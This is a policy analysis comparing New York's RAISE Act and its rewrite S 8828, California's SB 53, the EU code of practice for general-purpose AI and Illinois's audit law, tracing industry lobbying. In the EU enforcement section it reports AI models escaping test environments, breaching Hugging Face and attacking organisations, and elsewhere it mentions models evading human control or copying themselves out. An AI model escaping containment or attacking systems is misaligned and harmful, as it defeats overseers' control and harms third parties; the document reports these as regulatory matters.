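The table compares the passed bill, Hochul's December draft and the chapter amendment, S 8828. The middle column relies on three news reports: Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an...* (2025), Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

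| | Passed bill, June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | S 8828, signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same as the draft; basic duties for all frontier developers |
| Main duties | Publish a safety protocol; put safeguards in place; keep detailed test records | Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | The same as the draft, plus transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, registration and fees |
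| Ban on unsafe releases | Yes | No | No |
| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
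| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

Because the test changed from spending to revenue, companies that train very large models but sell little would have only the basic duties under S 8828, as in California, and would not face the main fines. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by the researcher Ilya Sutskever.

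The rewrite also dropped a clause on distillation, a technique in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The clause was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's sources said that removing it "let China off the hook". The text of the passed *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* only partly supports this. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its training cost more than $5 million, but the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. A company that had made only one cheap distilled model would have been exempt under either version.

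The maximum fines had begun to shrink before Hochul's draft. The March version of the bill set the maximum at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15 percent for later violations. The June version replaced these percentages with fixed sums, which were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. Hochul's draft capped every fine at $1 million, and legislators then won a $3 million limit for repeat violations.

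Some of California's language is stricter than what it replaced. The passed bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, while S 8828 lowers the threshold to more than 50 and adds models that evade human control. If a person used a model to cause harm, the passed bill attributed the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025) points out that these conditions disappeared. The passed bill also punished only false statements that a developer made knowingly, while S 8828 covers careless ones too.

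### The ban on unsafe releases

The most important sentence removed from the bill had stayed the same from the March print to the June print. It said a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A companion clause required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. The Attorney General could have sought a court order as well as a fine, so the state might have stopped a release before anyone was hurt.

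The ban did not depend on what the developer had found or believed, so it was broader than some summaries suggest when they describe it as applying if a developer's own tests showed an unreasonable risk. It also covered a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, because the bill defined "deploy" to include use by the developer. In S 8828, "deploy" covers only making a model available to others.

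Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives amateurs real help in making a nerve agent, and the developer releases it anyway. Under the passed bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to halt the release and fine the company up to $10 million. S 8828, the rewritten version, requires the company to publish a summary of the test results, with redactions where public safety requires them. The release is a violation only if the company committed in its own framework to hold such a model back.

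S 8828 requires each framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. Developers are bound by the rules they write there, so a vague rule restricts them much less than a strict one.

The best argument against the ban is that its scope was unclear. The bill did not define "unreasonable", and Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted "reasonable". In her approval memo, Hochul made a similar complaint about the whole bill. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes her objection that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Vagueness is a weaker reason to delete the ban than to define the term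 or let an agency define it, and S 8828 gives an agency the power to make rules.

No company published a proposal in 2025 that specifically asked New York to remove this sentence, though Anthropic had argued in 2024 against letting a state judge safety measures before any harm occurred. Anthropic has since moved somewhat closer to the idea. In its June 2026 framework, it favours an agency that could block a dangerous release, and its head of state policy told WIRED (2026) that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

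### Which incidents developers must report

Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but removed much of what it had covered. The passed bill covered theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Any of these had to be reported if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". S 8828 uses California's definition, under which a theft of weights is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

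San Francisco Public Press found that this change required copying just 12 lines from SB 53. Gounardes's office told the outlet he wrote the theft clause to close a loophole he saw in California's approach. If hackers copied a model's weights on a Monday and used them to plan an attack for the following month, the passed bill would have given the developer until about Thursday to report the theft. Under S 8828, the developer might have nothing to report until the attack.

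The new definition covers only harm that has already happened, except that a developer must report dangerous deception by a model even if nobody has been hurt. Lapowsky and San Francisco Public Press both describe the definition without this exception.

New York refused a longer reporting deadline that Anthropic had once requested in California. In 2024 the company asked California for 15 days instead of 72 hours, and SB 53 allows 15. Hochul's draft would have brought the longer period to New York. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes "strong efforts" to delay reporting to as many as 15 days, which failed. The reporting period in S 8828 also starts when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by postponing its formal conclusion.

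Hochul's memo mentioned another concession, which would let a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company describe the limits of its own knowledge. The reporting section of S 8828 does not include this concession. Trade associations had unsuccessfully asked California for a much stronger one, a general release from duties for such models.

### What else legislators gained and gave up

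The sponsors treated the result as a win. Their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists protections that go beyond California's, and Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". Apart from the deadline, their largest gain was the new office, which can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. In California, a department can only recommend changes to certain definitions.

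Large developers must pay for the office in proportional shares. They must also file a statement every two years that names their owners and contacts, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file. Several smaller edits point the same way:

- Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, where California asks how it "approaches" them.
- A developer that wants to send summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. In California it only has to notify the state.
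- The office can pass incident reports to other parts of government and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

S 8828 also removed provisions that received less attention than the release ban. The passed bill would have let the Attorney General demand a developer's safety protocol with almost no redactions, and it would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. S 8828 dropped the clause allowing court orders as well, so the state can fine a developer for breaking the act but cannot make it stop unless another statute gives it that power.

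### How much New York copied

San Francisco Public Press calculated that the "industry-friendly provisions" in the amendment match California's text by about 95 percent. That figure covers only the passages the outlet selected. The full act also contains New York's registration scheme and rule-making power. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) likewise found in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* that the act "directly copies" SB 53 in many places, including most of the legislative findings.

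The findings the New York State Senate copied from California include the statement that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. That statement's presence in New York's law is not evidence that the state's legislators examined company practice themselves.

New York also copied concessions that California had made. S 8828 repeats the three exclusions from catastrophic risk that trade associations had requested in California in July 2025. Their letter therefore probably shaped New York law, even if no one in Albany read it. S 8828 also repeats the good-faith exception for false statements, which California had added to satisfy opponents.

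S 8828 also repeats California's clause on federal incident-reporting rules, which resembles a much broader request in OpenAI's August 2025 letter. Because New York took the clause from SB 53, its presence in S 8828 is not further evidence that the letter influenced either state.

### What companies asked for

Industry groups opposed the bill before and after it passed, but most wanted Hochul to veto it rather than copy SB 53. On 10 June 2025, AI Alliance (2025), a group of technology companies and universities that promotes open-source AI, told legislative leaders that the bill's obligations were "unworkable". Nine signatories, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill in a letter published by R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

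Later that month, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark voiced "some concerns". Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* (2025) reported that he thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear and saw a risk to smaller companies. But Anthropic presented itself as a supporter of New York's law in December, after Hochul and the sponsors had agreed on the rewrite. OpenAI also backed the law when Hochul signed it, and both companies called for federal legislation.

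Venture capital firms led the campaign for a veto. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator as backers of the campaign. By 3 December, Alphabet and Meta had focused their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

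By December, the industry's request had changed. Axios reported that month that unnamed AI companies and start-ups had been urging major changes to the bill and "suggesting it more closely mirror SB 53". This report is the most direct evidence from the time that industry asked for what Hochul then proposed.

The sponsors said that opponents had spent millions, but the itemised sums are smaller. Transformer found lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and over $100,000 in digital advertising by the American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz supports. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) put the cost of a late advertising campaign by technology companies and universities at between $17,000 and $25,000. These figures exclude the lobbying budgets of Alphabet and Meta. They also exclude Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100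 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. The fund began running advertisements against Bores, who was standing for Congress, the same week Hochul sent back her draft.

Hochul had raised money from people on both sides. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought her campaign nearly $250,000. San Francisco Public Press, citing the *New York Times*, reported that she also raised funds in San Francisco. Ron Conway, an investor and one of the main funders of Leading the Future, helped her, as did Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions".

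### Displacement or harmonisation

Critics say that industry used a weaker law to displace a stronger one. Hochul described the result as "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government did nothing. The December 2025 draft is consistent with both explanations. California had already enacted SB 53, which New York could not change, so a governor who wanted one standard had to propose California's text, and one who wanted to please developers would have proposed it too.

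Lapowsky's sources gave the best evidence that Hochul was not simply passing on industry's requests. They said that in talks with legislators, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, and that Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. If that is right, she followed California's law more closely than the state's own technology lobby had wanted. But Tech:NYC was only one of the groups involved, and a company that operates nationally may value identical laws more than a better clause in one of them. On 19 December Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

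OpenAI has since claimed some of the credit. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Politico in May 2026 that the company was trying to get big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard without Congress, an approach he calls "reverse federalism" (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). He said OpenAI had had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, agreed that OpenAI had been influential but objected to that influence. He said the company had watered down New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's.

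The opponents' agreement on this fact makes it more credible, but each had a reason to exaggerate it, since a lobbyist gains from looking effective and an advocate gains from an opponent who looks powerful. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered California's policy, and Hochul's office did not respond to Politico. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) makes the more modest claim that New York "showed the approach could be adopted across jurisdictions".

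Gounardes, who took part in the talks, told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and would not see the sponsors' point of view. Phillips-Robins and Singer thought SB 53 probably seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash. They also value the convergence because it spares developers a second set of rules. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report behind SB 53, so he had a stake in seeing its approach spread.

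Neither a desire for uniformity nor a desire to help developers fully explains the compromise, since either motive alone would have led Hochul to resist a different deadline, a new regulator and a power to add requirements. She accepted all three but held firm on the revenue test, the release ban and the definition of an incident, which determine how far the state can act before harm occurs. Industry pressure probably helped to reopen the bill, and the desire for a common standard gave her a respectable reason to choose text that many companies could accept. No available record shows which mattered more to her.

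### Records that could settle the question

Lobbyists must file disclosures with the New York State Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government. City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026) took its 2025 total for state and city lobbying from the commission's annual report. These filings can show who paid whom, how much, and sometimes for what. One that Transformer examined described plans for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. A full search of the filings could show whether OpenAI lobbied Hochul's office on the RAISE Act between June and December 2025, which would test Lehane's claim, but it would not show what wording the company requested.

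The governor's own papers could help explain why her office chose SB 53 as the model. The most useful would be the December draft with its file history, any marked-up text from a company, and staff memos explaining the choice. A company's proposal to substitute California's text, dated before 9 December, would strongly support the critics. A staff memo from the summer recommending a common standard, written before the lobbying intensified, would support Hochul. A memo written before SB 53 became law on 29 September would also show whether her office wanted California's approach before it knew that California would enact it.

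## The EU code for general-purpose AI: drafts, access and company commitments

There are few public documents on Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act but many more on the EU's code of practice, including three drafts, a final text and extracts from companies' lobbying papers. Some company requests can be traced from one draft to the next, although a change that matches a request may have had another cause.

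### Three drafts and a late final text

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety and security. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the safety groups. With six vice-chairs, they wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is the part of the code that most resembles the American state laws.

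*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, puts the number of organisations at nearly 400. It examines how the drafting was run by the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the code.

The experts published a first draft in November 2024 and a second around the turn of the year. Comments on the second were due by 15 January 2025, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. The third draft followed on 11 March, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts warned that they might not have got to the passages they had left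 unchanged. A provision's survival from one draft to the next is therefore poor evidence that they had considered and rejected an objection to it.

The final text was due on 2 May. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reported a delay until summer, after widespread criticism and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies. On 3 July the experts showed participants an overview of the final text. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) reports that, in a letter dated the same day, 46 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission published the code a week later, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned.

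Anthropic's July 2025 proposal cannot be the source of the code's main ideas, because the code's first draft was eight months older. Those ideas could have come from the safety frameworks that companies had published since 2023, or from the Seoul commitments of 2024.

### The duties behind the safety chapter

The safety chapter turns the general duties in Article 55 of the AI Act into ten detailed commitments, which apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

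The chairs and vice-chairs say in a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, that they wrote the chapter assuming only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. A group of 5 to 15 companies has a lot of bargaining power, because the chapter would have lost much of its practical value if three or four of the largest developers had refused to sign.

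Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

### How the chapter compares with company safety frameworks

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again. For certain listed risks, it must define tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

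Larkfield, the invented developer from the comparison with SB 53, might set a tier at the point where a model could help a biology graduate produce a dangerous virus. If a new model scored just below that tier, Larkfield would have to allow a safety margin, since its tests might have underestimated the model's abilities or users might get around its safeguards. Larkfield could release the model only if it judged the risk acceptable even with that margin.

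Most of this was familiar to the companies. Anthropic already sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and OpenAI used "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. In Seoul, companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Under the code, a company follows a similar rule to help show that it complies with EU law. It must justify its decision to a regulator, but it still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

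| Subject | What signatories promise | Compared with earlier company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers, a safety margin, and forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Tiers match; compulsory forecasts go further |
| Safeguards | Protections that hold up against deliberate attempts to defeat them | Largely matches |
| Security of model weights | Protection against outside attackers, insiders and the models themselves | Aim matches; the detailed list of measures goes further |
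| Model reports | A full report to the AI Office by the time of release, with regular updates | Resembles a system card; detail and official access go further |
| Incident reports | A first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Fixed deadlines and a regulator go further |

The security commitment is unusually precise about the expected attackers. A company must protect its models against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It must also guard against employees who might steal a model, and against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The commitment does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

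Model reports must contain more than most system cards do. Companies must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that judgment. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. A company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith.

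The code's incident rules are stricter than California's in several respects. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so companies must report it even if nobody is hurt, which California and New York don't require. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* described the July 2025 version of SB 53 as an "even lighter touch version" of the EU code.

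People on both sides of the debate noticed that the code drew heavily on what companies were already doing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the third draft was based largely on companies' existing safety practices and international promises. Caroli and Uuk report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledged in February 2025 that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. At the time, Meta was attacking the second draft, then under discussion, as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Both views could be sincere, since a company may object to a legal duty to do what it already does by choice, but the Forum's acknowledgement makes it harder to accept that the draft's requirements were impossible to meet.

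Later company frameworks are less useful for this comparison. A November 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, covers frameworks from five American developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued their versions after the final code appeared, so any match may mean that the companies followed the code rather than shaped it.

The code's definitions also tie the legal standard to what companies do. "Best practice" means the methods accepted among providers of these models, and "state of the art" means research and technology that goes beyond best practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest companies had weakened key commitments. If they all lower their standards, best practice under the code could fall too. The AI Office can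 resist this under the state-of-the-art test by pointing to research that no company has yet adopted.

### Outside evaluation of models

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models but does not say that outsiders must do it. Industry lobbyists therefore asked the experts to make outside assessment voluntary. They also objected to giving evaluators unrestricted access, computing budgets and engineering support, because companies normally gave a few selected testers limited access. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an anonymous source at a non-profit who had seen "pushback from the tech industry" on this, but neither the source nor the group names a company.

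In a 2025 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

On outside assessment, the text moved towards the advocates' position. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the third draft for weakening other safeguards but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The final code requires independent evaluation before release, with two exceptions. The first covers models about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The second applies if a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the company must explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

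A company could abuse the second exception by demanding rare qualifications and starting its search late so that it finds no evaluators, though it would have to defend that search to a regulator. The code limits this abuse by listing the qualifications evaluators need, and it says 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide any available record of the model's step-by-step reasoning. Companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This promise is narrower than the legal protection California's expert group wanted for outside testers, because the companies choose who gets access.

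On the main question the request was inverted, since lobbyists asked for a voluntary measure and the code made it the rule.

### The list of risks that companies must assess

The clearest match between a company request and a change in the code concerns discrimination. The second draft divided risks into a compulsory list, which included "large-scale, illegal discrimination", and a weaker category of additional risks for companies to consider. In papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft each asked for discrimination to move to the weaker category. The third draft made that change.

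Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl obtained both papers, found that they made the request in identical words, and concluded that Google and Microsoft had coordinated their positions. The companies could instead have copied the sentence from a trade association, but that would still be a form of coordination. The papers are much better evidence than a similarity between a law and a company's published proposal, because they contain a specific request about a specific draft.

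They show that the change closely matched the request, but do not prove that the request caused it. The experts had a legal reason to make the change, since the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate on a large scale, so an expert who had never seen the lobbying papers might have concluded that large-scale discrimination did not qualify. In their statement, the chairs mention "challenging legal constraints" and difficult trade-offs, but do not say which provisions these affected.

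The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies must also compile their own list of other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. This is somewhat firmer than the third draft, which called such risks matters for "potential consideration". But a company can drop any risk that it decides does not meet the definition of a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft got most of what they had asked for.

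The final code kept harmful manipulation on its compulsory list, although not every leading developer treated it as a severe risk. In April 2025, three months before the final code, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September, two months after the code. On this point the code goes beyond the practice of at least one major signatory and beyond California's SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

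### What the public can read

The code gives the regulator far more information than the public. Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks, along with model reports redacted only where national security law requires it. They must publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the signatories' safeguards. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions, whether or not publication would reduce a particular risk.

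Before the final text was published, critics complained that the drafts required too little disclosure. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, said that the third draft "dramatically limits transparency requirements" and would make providers disclose little more than contact details.

Google still objected to parts of the code when it announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned about requirements that could expose trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. The final text lets companies omit such secrets from the published summaries, but it does not protect commercial information from the regulator. His objection therefore has more force against the full reports to the AI Office.

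This provision is harder to trace to a company than the change on discrimination is. The extracts from lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory published do not cover whether companies should publish their safety frameworks. Developers also disagreed on this, since Anthropic wanted American law to require publication.

### What the lobbying investigation found

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policymaking, did its investigation with LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims. They used confidential papers by Meta, Google and Microsoft, and a paper that the employers' association BusinessEurope had sent to a Swedish ministry. They also interviewed people who took part in the drafting, some of whom asked for anonymity.

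They found that companies had better access to the experts than other participants did. Developers of general-purpose models attended separate workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes.

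Those other participants had to use large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

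In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the plenary meetings, but the number of participants does not measure how much time each had with the drafters.

The investigation also examined three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture had bought Intellera, and the research centre CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Sources said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, which could have affected what the experts noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet,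 2025) reports that the two groups prepared a complaint about the consultancies to the European Ombudsman.

The groups inferred from the unequal access and the changes in the third draft that large technology companies had "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code". The evidence for unequal access is good, but the evidence that it caused the changes is weaker. In the groups' best example, Google and Microsoft made their request about discrimination in papers to member states, which a company without a seat in the workshops could also have sent.

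There was also a practical reason for the workshops, because only developers could tell the experts whether a proposed test or security measure would work inside their companies. Caroli and Uuk called the arrangement understandable for this reason, but objected that civil society did not get the same treatment. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting, and Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes him, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

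### The Commission's answer and later criticism

The Commission denied favouring anyone. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that no one received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in which the experts list "provider workshops" among the ways they would collect feedback for the final round. Regnier's denial also concerned the process and did not address whether the text had become weaker.

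A more serious accusation came two months later, on 30 June, from Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI governance. They wrote that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They did not publish documents to support this, and Regnier's reply came too early to address it.

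They also explained that a voluntary code gives companies leverage because some officials measured its success by how many large American companies signed it, so a company could threaten to refuse and ask for concessions. In February, months before the final text, Meta said it would not sign. Walker called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" the same month, according to Haeck (2025) in Politico. The Trump administration added to the pressure by sending the Commission a letter against the code.

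The threats may have worked on some subjects, but the companies did not steadily weaken the code from draft to draft. The list of risks became narrower, and the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft also reduced protection for whistleblowers, but the rules on outside evaluation became stricter. On copyright, the third draft met many of the companies' demands, but Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* found that the final version replaced "best efforts" wording with binding commitments.

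Industry groups still objected to the final code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association said it imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to Transformer. Google was more positive than it had been in February. Walker said the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". This suggests that the text had moved in Google's direction, though he did not say which changes the company welcomed.

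### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that signed the whole code. Of the largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is relevant only to the few signatories whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission's list also includes IBM and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, but not the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

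Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had signed the letter of 3 July that asked for a two-year pause. About a week later, the company said it would sign the code and called the rules "manageable". Transformer pointed out that this made it harder for bigger companies to say they could not comply.

Meta refused to sign the code even after the experts moved discrimination off the compulsory list and softened other provisions. By refusing, it also gave up a place in the Signatory Taskforce, which is chaired by the AI Office and discusses how to apply the code consistently. The taskforce gives signatories a regular channel to the regulator now that the drafting is over.

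### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers come from the AI Act, so they apply to Meta as well as to the code's signatories.

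The first known test of the code involves two companies that signed all of it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. It had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The code's safety chapter contains detailed commitments on all three subjects.

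Several other commitments appear relevant to the two incidents. Signatories promise to isolate models during development to reduce the risk that one copies itself to outside systems, and to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. These reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI and Anthropic met the deadline.

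Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act exempts research activities, which may give OpenAI and Anthropic a defence. Both incidents happened during testing, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports a broad view of the companies' responsibilities, because its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout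 a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. If the research exemption covers the two incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic could have broken promises in the code without breaking the law.

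## Independent safety audits: removed in California, enacted in Illinois

Signatories of the EU code promise outside evaluation of their models, but no American state requires it. Illinois comes closest with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they keep their promises and obey the law. The audit does not assess how dangerous their models are. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but deleted it before the final vote. The California, New York and Illinois laws use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the audit requirement is one of the few large differences between them. That makes it a useful test of whether company preferences explain what each state enacted.

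### What the act requires

Illinois requires audits of large frontier developers, which it defines as California does. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements. The audit does not cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers because they are in other sections.

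The Illinois act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the act does not define.

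Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, a developer may make them read on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Their report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. It must also disclose the auditors' names, methods and conflicts of interest.

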